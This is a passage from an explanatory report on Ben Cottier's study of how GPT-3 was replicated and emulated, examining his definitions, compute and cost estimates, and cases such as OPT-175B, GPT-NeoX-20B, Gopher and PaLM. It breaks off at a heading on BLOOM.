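# Ben Cottier's case study of how GPT-3 was replicated and emulated

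## What Cottier studied and how he defined a copy of GPT-3

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper. OpenAI trained it on a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. Given a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions and do three-digit sums with no further training for the task. In December 2022 Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and later a researcher at Epoch AI, published "The replication and emulation of GPT-3", a study of how other developers came to have similar models. It covers who built them, how long the work took and how much it cost.

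The post is the fourth in a series of nine, all of which appear on Rethink Priorities' page *Ben Cottier*. Other posts in the series cover the cost of running models like GPT-3, what drives their spread, how developers decide what to publish, and the consequences for AI governance. The work was Cottier's first major research project in that field.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training sets their values, which are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model independently of its maker. At two bytes per number, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes. NVIDIA's A100, which Cottier considered the best AI chip on the market in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even running GPT-3 takes several chips at once.

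Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3 processed 300 billion of them in training. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four more when training corrects the prediction. For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15E+23 FLOP (315 followed by 21 zeros). OpenAI's own figure is 3.14E+23.

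Developers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, usually scored as a percentage of correct answers.

### Why OpenAI kept the weights, and why copies matter

OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, its training process and its hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training starts, but it never released the weights. Customers could use the model through an API, an online service that takes in text and returns text. Anyone who wanted their own copy had to train one without OpenAI's training code. Cottier guesses that the published hyperparameters alone save an imitator about 8% of the total compute cost. In the sixth post of the series, *Publication decisions for large language models*, he identifies protecting commercial property and fear of misuse as two apparent motives among developers who withheld their models. He counts OpenAI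 among those motivated partly by fear of misuse.

Cottier studied the imitators because he was concerned about what he calls transformative AI, future AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the opening summary of his series for Rethink Priorities, he argues that the spread of AI technology affects when such AI arrives, who builds it, how far ahead that developer is and how many others are close behind. A developer just behind the leader can save effort by following the leader's results, and may overtake if it has expertise the leader lacks. Cottier expects such close competition to make developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

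The spread of models also has benefits. Outsiders can scrutinise the leading developers, safety researchers get models to experiment on, and defenders get tools against misuse. Cottier's best guess is that spread does net harm by default, because more people work on improving AI's capabilities than on scrutiny or safety, but he says he has not reasoned this through. Readers who disagree can still use the case study, because its findings on how fast and cheaply others can build a model don't depend on that guess.

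GPT-3 was a convenient case because so many people wanted to reproduce it, and because Toby Shevlane had already examined OpenAI's release strategy in a 2022 thesis. Cottier also thought that transformative systems might resemble large language models, and he expected the history to improve forecasts even if they didn't.

### Replication, emulation and the GPT-3-like model

Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of trained models, code, datasets and methods from one developer to others. The recipient can obtain something that does roughly the same job rather than the same object, so training a new model can count. Diffusion can also happen through open publication, a leak, theft or extortion. Cottier concentrated on the open and legal routes. He concedes that his method favours them, because thieves rarely publicise what they do, but he was 80% confident that these routes were the most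 common and important in his cases.

Replication is his strictest category. A developer has to train a model from scratch, with the same architecture as an existing one and with the intention of copying it. The new model's scores must then differ from the original's by no more than two percentage points on the benchmarks for which both have results. (The series summary says 2% and omits the intention, but Cottier relies on intention when he lists who tried to replicate GPT-3.)

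Under the two-point limit, a model can qualify if it scores close to GPT-3 on the tests its makers reported, however it performs on others. The limit excludes a model that scores clearly lower and, read literally, one that scores clearly higher. The rule about architecture excludes more models. For example, a smaller model trained on more text could equal GPT-3 on every test and still not be a replica. The two-point limit is hard to apply to models trained mainly on Chinese or Korean text because their scores can't be compared fairly with those of a mostly English model.

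Cottier calls the 2% figure "somewhat arbitrary". He based it partly on his rough sense of how much such a gap would matter to a user, and partly on Meta's paper on OPT-175B, which describes the model's performance as "comparable" to GPT-3's. This is an awkward basis for the threshold, since OPT-175B was the main candidate he had to judge with it. He found that OPT-175B just passed, but later withdrew that verdict.

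Emulation means building a model of similar design and equal or better ability without setting out to copy the original. In Cottier's taxonomy it falls under "incremental research", where a developer makes a fairly small change to existing methods and gets a comparable or better result. He included emulation because training had become so expensive that hardly anyone attempted a true copy. He reasoned that a developer who could build a comparable model could probably have replicated GPT-3 as well. That seems right about engineering ability, but emulation is weaker evidence of how quickly GPT-3 could be replicated, because an emulator may have been working towards such a model before GPT-3 appeared.

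To decide which emulators to count, Cottier defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense network that

- learned to predict the next token of text,
- used at least 1E+23 FLOP of training compute, and
- had enough training data to roughly follow known scaling laws, the measured regularities by which a language model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow.

In a dense network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. "Mixture-of-experts" networks, which use only a portion of their parameters at a time, fall outside Cottier's definition even if they outscore GPT-3. He accepts that some of the models he excluded may matter for much the same reasons as the ones he included.

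The compute floor is about a third of what GPT-3 used, and there is no ceiling, so much larger models qualify. Cottier used compute as a proxy for ability because developers report benchmark results inconsistently, while anyone who knows N and D can estimate C. He admits that the proxy is flawed, since a developer can waste any amount of compute. Still, compute reflects the amount of training data, which a parameter count does not. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model from a group that included Huawei, has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, so the formula above gives 5.0E+22 FLOP, half the floor and about a sixth of GPT-3's total.

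GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from the independent research collective EleutherAI, also falls below the minimum of 1E+23 FLOP, though perhaps only narrowly. Cottier gives two figures for it in different places, 5.0E+22 and 9.3E+22 FLOP, and the higher one is within his margin of error of the minimum.

### Nine case studies and a survey of thirteen models

Cottier studied nine models in depth and recorded his findings in a public database. He started by filtering an existing catalogue of machine-learning systems for dense language models above 1E+23 FLOP. He added models that other people mentioned to him, asked EleutherAI's co-founder Connor Leahy about attempts to replicate GPT-3, and went through a list of recent Chinese models. He then prioritized models that resembled GPT-3, that aimed to copy it, or that it seemed to have influenced. The nine are a sensible sample for learning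 how imitators worked, but a poor one for judging how much GPT-3 influenced the field as a whole, because he selected partly for that influence.

The survey was broader and shallower. Cottier looked for every model up to 1 September 2022 that plausibly met his definition of GPT-3-like, and counted 13:

- GPT-3 itself
- Gopher and Chinchilla, from the London laboratory DeepMind
- LaMDA-PT and PaLM, from Google
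- OPT-175B, from Meta
- Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA
- Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli startup AI21 Labs
- HyperClova, from the South Korean internet company Naver
- Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu
- BLOOM, from the international collaboration BigScience
- GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing

Cottier's survey of GPT-3-like models and his set of case studies partly overlap and together include 15 models. Seven of the nine case studies cover GPT-3-like models. The other two are on PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, which he kept because they looked like failed efforts to produce such a model. Six models in the survey did not get a full case study. He passed over HyperClova, for instance, because half an hour of searching turned up little beyond a press release, and he spent only about two hours on GLM-130B. He names Megatron-Turing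 NLG as the most notable omission.

The project took roughly 500 hours. Besides papers and announcements, Cottier drew on interviews or emails with about 30 people, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Few of them had worked on the nine models he studied. He got information directly from developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, Gopher and BLOOM, but mostly failed to do so for other models. His figures for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, the two models central to the study, therefore rest on published documents and his own inference. Cottier warns in the database notes that the database is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable available. His manager reviewed the entire series but was not an expert on the subject. Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022, so he took little account of later events.

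### Ranges and dates

Most of Cottier's numbers come with a 90% confidence interval (90% CI), a range he thought 90% likely to contain the true value. Where he had no systematic way to calculate one, he asked himself what range he would be willing to bet on. The intervals therefore often express his personal belief rather than the statistical error of a measurement.

| Quantity | Usual 90% range | Applied to GPT-3 |
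|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 to 2 times the central estimate | 3.1E+23 FLOP: about 1.6E+23 to 6.3E+23 |
| Cost of the final training run | 0.4 to 2.7 times the central estimate | $12 million: $5 million to $33 million |
| Size of the core team | about 50% either way | 25 people: about 12 to 38 |

The final training run is the one that produces the finished model, so its cost excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts. The core team consists of the people who, judging by a paper's list of contributions, directly produced the model and ran its main benchmarks. Cottier left out those who tested only for bias or toxicity. His cost estimates have a range of about a factor of two and a half in either direction, so two models whose estimates are closer than that could easily be in the wrong order. He was generally about 80% confident in his judgment of whether a model was worse than,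 similar to or better than GPT-3.

A model's production date is when it finished training, and its publication date is when the outside world learned of it. DeepMind, for example, finished training Gopher in December 2020 but published its paper a year later. Where developers did not disclose a production date, Cottier estimated a range, between one and eight months wide.

The table that opens Rethink Priorities' summary mixes the dates when models finished training with the dates when they were published. It gives seven months from GPT-3's publication until a better model existed, and 23 months until what Cottier then judged a successful replication. The seven months end when Gopher finished training, but the 23 months end when Meta published OPT-175B. Cottier dates the end of OPT-175B's training to January 2022, about 20 months after GPT-3's paper. Gopher was published around a year and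 a half after GPT-3, so the two models were published months apart, but the table puts more than a year between them.

The starting date is similarly uncertain. Cottier estimates that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have. Publication is still the natural starting point for measuring how quickly rivals responded, since most of them knew little about GPT-3 before then. But counting from May 2020 understates OpenAI's lead, because the model already existed when the paper came out.

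## OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B, the two attempts to copy GPT-3

By July 2022 Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. Connor Leahy told him of two more candidates, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Russian bank Sber and a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese model, but both were far too small to match GPT-3. OPT-175B came much closer, and Cottier used it as his standard example of what replicating GPT-3 costs.

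### What Meta copied and what it changed

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that their primary goal was to replicate GPT-3. They wanted researchers outside a few rich laboratories to be able to study such a model. Meta published the training code, a logbook of the training run and the weights of smaller models with up to 66 billion parameters. It gave the OPT-175B weights, on request and under a non-commercial licence, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry.

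The main dimensions match those that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report for GPT-3. Both models are transformers, the standard neural network design for language models. Both have 96 layers, represent each token internally as 12,288 numbers and take in up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Other settings differ:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | full and sparse layers alternate | no sparse layers mentioned |
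| Activation function | GeLU | ReLU |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |
| Tokens per batch | 3.2 million | 2 million |
| Training corpus | about 500 billion tokens | about 180 billion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Chips | NVIDIA V100 | NVIDIA A100 |

Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. In GPT-3, every second layer limits this step to a narrow band of nearby tokens. This sparse attention probably makes little difference to the cost comparison, because it saves negligible compute in models above 100 billion parameters, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). It could still affect quality. The activation function is a simple formula each layer applies to its intermediate results. One such function, GeLU, typically gives somewhat better language models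 than another, ReLU. Read literally, Cottier's requirement of an identical architecture would exclude OPT-175B whatever its scores, but he evidently considered the design close enough.

The training text differed more. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered it by its similarity to high-quality reference texts, which left 570 gigabytes. They then added a second set of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia, and sampled the better sources more often. GPT-3 trained on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

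Meta combined existing collections: books, stories, news articles, Reddit threads and eight parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's public training set. It left out the other parts, in some cases because they seemed to make training unstable. The corpus had 180 billion tokens and training was scheduled for 300 billion, so OPT-175B went through the corpus about 1.7 times on average.

### A difficult training run

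Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 chips, each of which reached up to 147 teraflop/s (trillion operations a second). Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, staff paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy. They took more than 100 machines out of service in total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

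Training was also unstable. At times the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, rose sharply. The team would then return to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate, so that each update changed the parameters less. Early in the run, the team tightened the limit on how much a single batch could change the model. It briefly tried a different optimiser, the algorithm that computes the updates, but switched back when progress stalled. It also moved to a newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's open-source software for splitting a large model across many chips.

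Some of these improvised changes may have harmed the finished model, but nobody knows which, if any. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing each change separately would have taken far more compute.

### Comparing the costs

| Cottier's estimate (90% CI in brackets) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
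| Compute for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| From project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The second row adds the cost of experiments and failed attempts. Cottier assumed, based on intuition and one expert's opinion, that a whole project uses about three times as much compute as its final run, with a 90% range of two to five times. Yet his $49 million estimate for the whole GPT-3 project is about four times the $12 million for its final run, probably because he multiplied whole ranges, which are skewed towards high values. If both ranges are lognormal, a common choice for such skewed quantities, their averages multiply to about $50 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B, close to his figures. So the $49 million appears to be an average raised by the high end of its range, while the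 $12 million is nearer the middle of its own range.

For OPT-175B, the multiplier may be too high. In a footnote on carbon emissions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that experiments, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled their total. Doubling $1.7 million gives $3.4 million, below Cottier's range for the project.

Cottier's core team size of 11 is also questionable. It matches the number of people the paper's contribution list names under pre-training, but his definition of a core team also includes those who ran the main benchmarks. The list names four more people only for that work, which would bring the total to 15, still within his margin of error.

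The 78 days are a poor guide to how quickly a newcomer could copy GPT-3. The training run took about two months, which left two or three weeks for preparation. Meta could prepare that quickly partly because it had already built dense models with up to 13 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion.

#### Why the final run became seven times cheaper

Cottier's main explanation is better hardware. OpenAI used V100 chips, which peak at 125 teraflop/s. Meta used A100s, which peak at 312 teraflop/s, and Google Cloud charged similar prices for the two chips in 2022. Meta's version of the A100 also has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 for the V100, so a model fits on fewer chips. Cottier concluded from the differences in speed and memory that the A100 can be up to six times as efficient.

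The memory part of that argument is doubtful. A developer who needs more chips to hold a model also gets more arithmetic per hour from them, so the bill doesn't rise in proportion. Extra memory helps mainly by reducing the time that chips spend exchanging data, which raises hardware utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Cottier said in a later comment that he should have mentioned utilisation. Reported utilisation was 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B.

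Peak speed and utilisation together account for most of the fall:

- GPT-3: 125 × 0.21 ≈ 26 teraflop/s per chip
- OPT-175B: 312 × 0.47 ≈ 147 teraflop/s per chip

The second figure is about 5.6 times the first. Peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5 and utilisation for 2.2, so the two contributed nearly equally, although Cottier thought utilisation mattered less than the chips' specifications. He cautioned that developers may measure utilisation differently, for example as an average over the run or as a maximum. Meta's "up to 147" suggests a maximum.

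#### Checking the $1.7 million

Cottier's figure for OPT-175B is easy to reproduce. Suppose that the run needed as much compute as GPT-3, that every chip always worked at 147 teraflop/s, and that Meta paid the Google Cloud list price Cottier used elsewhere, $2.934 per A100 per hour:

- 3.1E+23 FLOP ÷ 147 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 2.1 billion chip-seconds
- 2.1 billion chip-seconds ≈ 586,000 chip-hours
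- 586,000 × $2.934 ≈ $1.72 million

The same method at 26 teraflop/s gives GPT-3 a cost of about $9.6 million, somewhat under Cottier's $12 million but well within his range.

However, 992 chips would get through 586,000 chip-hours in about 25 days, and Meta's run lasted two months. Paying for all 992 chips for 60 days at the same price would cost

992 × 24 × 60 × $2.934 ≈ $4.2 million

This is about two and a half times Cottier's estimate for the final run and well above the $2.3 million at the top of his range. Even with Google Cloud's 37% discount for a one-year commitment, the bill would be $2.6 million. Meta's actual bill may have been lower still, and some of the chips may have done other work during the interruptions. But $1.7 million is the price of a run without failures, at the highest speed Meta reported. The seven-to-one ratio may be more reliable than the dollar figure, since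 OpenAI presumably lost time to failures too.

### Did OPT-175B succeed?

Meta tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks and compared its scores mainly with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3. Meta left two tasks out of the overall average, one that seemed to favour OPT-175B and one that seemed to favour GPT-3. Cottier found that OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across the other 14, so it just met his threshold for a replication.

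The results varied a lot between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Without any worked examples in the input, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Results on another three tasks were erratic, probably because the test sets were small. One set has only 56 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 1.8 percentage points, which is nearly all of Cottier's margin.

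Zhang and colleagues are less clear about tests with worked examples in the input. In the text they describe OPT's performance as similar to GPT-3's, but in a caption they say it "lags behind". This matters because Brown and colleagues had emphasised GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples.

Meta also reported behavior that Cottier's comparison did not cover. OPT-175B followed direct instructions poorly, often writing a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It repeated itself and could get stuck in loops. It was better than OpenAI's API model at detecting hate speech, but more likely to produce toxic text.

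After Cottier published the series, two readers objected to his verdict. One reported that practitioners often found OPT much worse than GPT-3, and worse even than the far smaller GPT-NeoX-20B. This reader suspected that the benchmark scores had become targets and no longer measured general ability. The other had formed the same impression of OPT from conversations, blogs and social media.

The first reader also saw a weakness in the objection, because the GPT-3 that people were using in 2022 was very different from the 2020 model. OpenAI had since trained its API models to follow instructions, and OPT-175B had no such training. Cottier replied that this was probably not a significant problem, because Meta's main benchmark comparison used OpenAI's original results. That is a good defence of the benchmark comparison, but the disappointed users may have had a later version in mind, so their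 reports are weaker evidence about the original GPT-3 than about its successors.

Cottier nevertheless accepted the objection. He wrote that if he were starting again and could reconsider his definition of success, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. He explained that he had more or less sat on the finished report for a few months and missed important new evidence. On 23 January 2023 he added a note to the series summary saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both "very likely to have significantly worse capability overall" than GPT-3. He left the rest of the report unchanged for lack of time.

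OPT-175B therefore still counts as a success in the tables and headline findings. If it isn't counted, Cottier's list contains no successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, and the 23 months are the time until Meta published a model that came close to GPT-3 but didn't match it. The $1.7 million is the estimated cost of that attempt. It may still be a fair guide to the computing cost of a run of that size, but it can't show how much more work or money a real match would have taken.

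The change also affects a claim in the next post in the series. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* argues that the difficulty of getting enough compute was the largest obstacle to the spread of GPT-3-like models until the release of OPT-175B made them much more accessible. That release, in May 2022, did give researchers access to a model of GPT-3's size and type, but on Cottier's revised view it was less capable than GPT-3.

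### Data quality as an explanation

In *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, machine-learning researcher Jingfeng Yang (2023) proposes reasons for the shortfall. Yang counts a model as a failure if it is roughly as large as GPT-3 or larger but does not match the results in OpenAI's original paper. By that standard, both OPT-175B and BLOOM failed "to some extent".

Yang supports this verdict partly with users' experience and with HELM, Stanford University's programme for testing many language models under the same conditions. However, both comparisons are with OpenAI's newer API models. Yang anticipates this objection and argues that instruction-trained versions of OPT and BLOOM were still much worse than OpenAI's equivalent. But the developers used different instruction training, so the gap can't be attributed to the underlying models alone.

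Yang's leading explanation is the training text, and in particular:

- **Filtering.** OpenAI used a classifier, a program that sorts text by quality, to remove poor web pages. Meta did not take this step.
- **Duplicates.** Both teams removed repeated documents, but Meta found the Pile especially full of them and advised later users to clean it further. Yang suspects that many remained in OPT's training text, though he notes newer evidence that duplicates do less harm than researchers had thought.
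- **Variety.** GPT-3's corpus contained a larger share of general web text. Yang applies this point mainly to BLOOM.

Yang also blames Meta's training methods, including mid-run changes, the ReLU activation function and a constant batch size, where OpenAI had increased the batch size gradually. He suspects OPT-175B's number format too, float16, which covers a narrower range of values than the newer bfloat16 and so handles sudden spikes less well. But float16 can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, and by Yang's own account float16 was the only reduced-precision format available on them.

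Data quality is the most plausible of these explanations. The two models have almost the same size and processed the same number of tokens, so scale can't account for much, but their training texts differed greatly in amount and selection. Repetition alone is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-3 was also trained on some sources several times. But OpenAI chose to repeat its best sources, while Meta had too little text to avoid repetition. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* offers some experimental support. Its models did better on new tasks without worked examples when they were trained on varied, high-quality text, though they had only 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues themselves suspected that better and more varied data explained the strong results of Google's PaLM.

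Nobody has tested the explanation directly by retraining OPT-175B on better text. Yang notes that a single attempt would occupy about 1,000 A100 chips for at least two months. If the explanation is right, Cottier's comparison of compute and staff leaves out an important factor, the quality of the training text. OpenAI outlined how it selected its training text but released neither the text nor a ready-made way to reproduce it.

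### GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI began with the aim of replicating GPT-3, according to Sid Black, the largest contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B. The group finished training the model on 25 January 2022 and announced it in February. The model has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Black told Cottier that EleutherAI spent essentially none of its own money on the project, because the cloud company CoreWeave donated the computing power.

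Black and Stella Biderman did most of the work, with Black doing more than twice as much as Biderman. They reached 117 teraflop/s per A100, or 38% utilisation, not far below Meta's 47%. About a third of their compute went on preliminary work, so the whole project used only about one and a half times as much compute as the final run.

Biderman warned Cottier against treating that as normal. The group had already trained several models with one to four billion parameters and one with six billion, and it had asked researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for advice. But it tested less than it should have because compute was scarce, and it "probably got a bit lucky".

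Cottier's post mistakenly describes GPT-NeoX-20B's training compute, 9.3E+22 FLOP, as roughly three times GPT-3's, when it is about 30% of GPT-3's. The series summary gives a lower figure, 5.0E+22 FLOP, which is about a sixth of GPT-3's. Using the higher figure, the final run would have cost about $650,000 at EleutherAI's own training speed and the Google Cloud price used above. A run on the scale of GPT-3 would have cost about $2.2 million, so EleutherAI would have needed a donation more than three times as large.

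Cottier judged GPT-NeoX-20B a failed replication because it is smaller than GPT-3 and performs significantly worse. A commenter with the username cfoster0 objected that EleutherAI could have gone further but chose not to. If so, GPT-NeoX-20B is still not a copy of GPT-3, but its shortfall is weaker evidence that independent groups are unable to produce one.

Black told Cottier that he thought the GPT-NeoX-20B team lacked compute more than talent. Cottier inferred from this, with 65% confidence, that the team could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough hardware. He also pointed out that people tend to underestimate how hard it is to train a 175-billion-parameter model until they have done it. Meta's experience supports that caution, since its team had more money, more staff and nearly a thousand chips, and still fell short of GPT-3.

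## Gopher, PaLM, BLOOM and the other models that emulated GPT-3

Most developers of models like GPT-3 set out to do incremental research rather than copy it. Cottier classes all nine models in his survey that came between GPT-3 and OPT-175B this way. DeepMind and Google built larger networks, AI21 Labs gave its model a larger token vocabulary, and Naver, Inspur and Baidu worked mainly in Korean or Chinese. Cottier guesses that such changes make a model more useful and bring its developers more attention than a copy would. The developers did not make the weights of any of the nine models widely available.

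The table follows the order in which Cottier thinks the models finished training. It includes PanGu-alpha, which fell below his compute floor.

| Model | Developer | Type of organisation | Finished training | Published | Cottier's verdict against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei, Recurrent AI, Peking University, Peng Cheng Laboratory | Companies, university and state-backed laboratory | about October 2020 | April 2021 | Worse |
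| Gopher | DeepMind | Company | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperClova | Naver | Large company | about May 2021 | May 2021 | Plausibly as powerful |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Start-up | about June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | Large companies | about July 2021 | October 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | Large company | about July 2021 | October 2021 | Likely as powerful |
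| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | Large company, with state-backed computing | about September 2021 | December 2021 | Likely as powerful |
| PaLM | Google | Large company | about November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Company, academics and state agencies | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar; from January 2023, very likely significantly worse |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu.AI | University and start-up | by August 2022 | August 2022 | Probably better |

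Some of these judgments rest on little evidence. Cottier inferred that Yuan 1.0 was about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English because it used about 12% more training compute, without assessing what the model could do. For HyperClova, even the training compute is uncertain. One database lists 5.4E+22 FLOP without a source, while the model size and token count in Naver's press release imply 6.9E+23, nearly thirteen times as much. Cottier gave a 50% chance that HyperClova was at least as powerful as GPT-3. If the lower figure is right, HyperClova does not belong among his 13 GPT-3-like models.

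The survey also missed at least one model, YaLM-100B, from the Russian internet company Yandex. *Petals* (2022), a paper on running large models collaboratively, lists it as a release by Khrushchev and colleagues, alongside OPT-175B and GLM-130B. Yandex trained it for 65 days on 800 A100 chips. Even at a tenth of the chips' peak speed, that comes to 1.4E+23 FLOP, which is above Cottier's minimum. Yandex put the weights online in June 2022 for anyone to download. In *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy* (2022), Cottier was 80% confident that no GPT-3-like model except OPT-175B had been widely available for download before July 2022. YaLM-100B appears to be a counterexample.

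### Two clocks

Cottier's headline delay of seven months for Gopher runs to the end of its training, while his 23-month delay for OPT-175B runs to its publication. The table below measures both models, and PaLM, in the same ways.

| Months | Gopher | PaLM | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3's publication to the end of the model's training | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| From GPT-3's publication to the model's publication | 18 | 22 | 23 |
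| From the end of GPT-3's training to the end of the model's training | 14 | 25 | 27 |

Gopher preceded OPT-175B by 13 months by training date but by only five by publication date. The last row is the best measure of OpenAI's technical lead, though it relies on Cottier's low-confidence guess that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019. By that measure, DeepMind took 14 months to pass OpenAI, twice the headline figure.

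Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a better model than GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG, two months before DeepMind described Gopher. Anyone who relied on announcements would have thought that no model surpassed GPT-3 for more than 16 months. Cottier's statement that others produced GPT-3-like models "as early as May 2021" is true only of published models, because Gopher already existed by then.

Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, told him that DeepMind withheld the model's code, data and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier speculates that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason.

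### DeepMind, Google and the role of attention

Gopher has 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, and was trained on the same number of tokens. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared Gopher with the best earlier language model result on each of 124 tasks and found that it did better on about 81% of them. This was a harder test than a comparison with GPT-3 alone. The gains from size were largest in reading comprehension and fact-checking, and smaller in logic and mathematics.

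DeepMind also had far more text than it needed. It trained on 12.8% of the tokens in its collection, whereas Meta had to reuse text from its smaller corpus. Rae and colleagues found that successive rounds of filtering and removing duplicates improved their models' results, which fits the view that poorer data hurt OPT-175B's performance.

Google took until about November 2021 to finish PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that is clearly better than GPT-3. It probably could have done so sooner. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google's "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that such a model might not have been a priority. Cottier concludes that Google was slower because it was less interested in larger language models, while DeepMind had already begun to see their importance. He advises developers to think as carefully about what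 they publicise as about what they publish, because attention to a result matters as much as its publication.

The comparison is a weak basis for that lesson. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and he told Cottier that DeepMind started scaling up language models soon afterwards. GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but DeepMind had already begun by May 2020. PaLM was also a much larger project. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens using about 2.5E+24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute and about four times Gopher's. By September 2021 Google already had LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that meets Cottier's definition of GPT-3-like, though he thinks it was probably worse than GPT-3. Google's delay was therefore at most 15 months for a model in GPT-3's class, and 18 months for PaLM, which was far beyond GPT-3.

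Willingness to spend may explain OpenAI's lead over DeepMind as much as attention does. Cottier acknowledges that the two labs may have been equally aware of what larger models could do, and that OpenAI may have been more willing to bet on them.

There is better evidence that a model can be published without attracting much attention, at least from the public. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style and published no blog post with it. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of OpenAI's API posted demonstrations on Twitter. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software. But researchers at rival laboratories could learn of GPT-3 from the paper. Cottier writes that the publicity from the demonstrations seemed to speed the spread of such models significantly, though elsewhere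 in the series he is very uncertain whether it influenced the leading developers.

#### How much sooner did GPT-3 make its rivals?

One commenter told Cottier that she cared less about the delays themselves than about how much sooner the other projects happened because of GPT-3, since a decision not to publish could have changed that. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models by six months at both DeepMind and Google, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this speedup came from inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity.

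He started by estimating how much later a model like GPT-3 would have appeared if the field had kept to its existing course:

- The average trend in training compute pointed to 25 months later (weight 30%).
- The upper end of the trend, where the most expensive models lie, pointed to two months later (weight 50%).
- A researcher's offhand remark suggested a year (weight 20%).

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier then used his judgement to cut this to six months, partly because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and partly because interest in language models had been growing since 2018.

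More than two-thirds of the 11 months comes from the average trend, which Cottier considered less relevant than the upper end. The average-trend estimate is itself an average of five extrapolations that range from nine to 75 months. The other two estimates alone give about five months, so six is not unreasonable. But almost none of the calculation concerns DeepMind or Google. For those two, Cottier had a few remarks from Irving and Turc, and he says he knew almost nothing about either company's plans. They are also not independent cases, since Alphabet owned both.

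The other emulators offer some support for the idea that GPT-3 prompted imitation. Five models in the table finished training between May and September 2021. Projects like these take well under a year, so Cottier infers that most of them began after OpenAI's paper. However, NVIDIA announced the A100 the same month the paper appeared, so some developers may also have been responding to better hardware.

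### BLOOM

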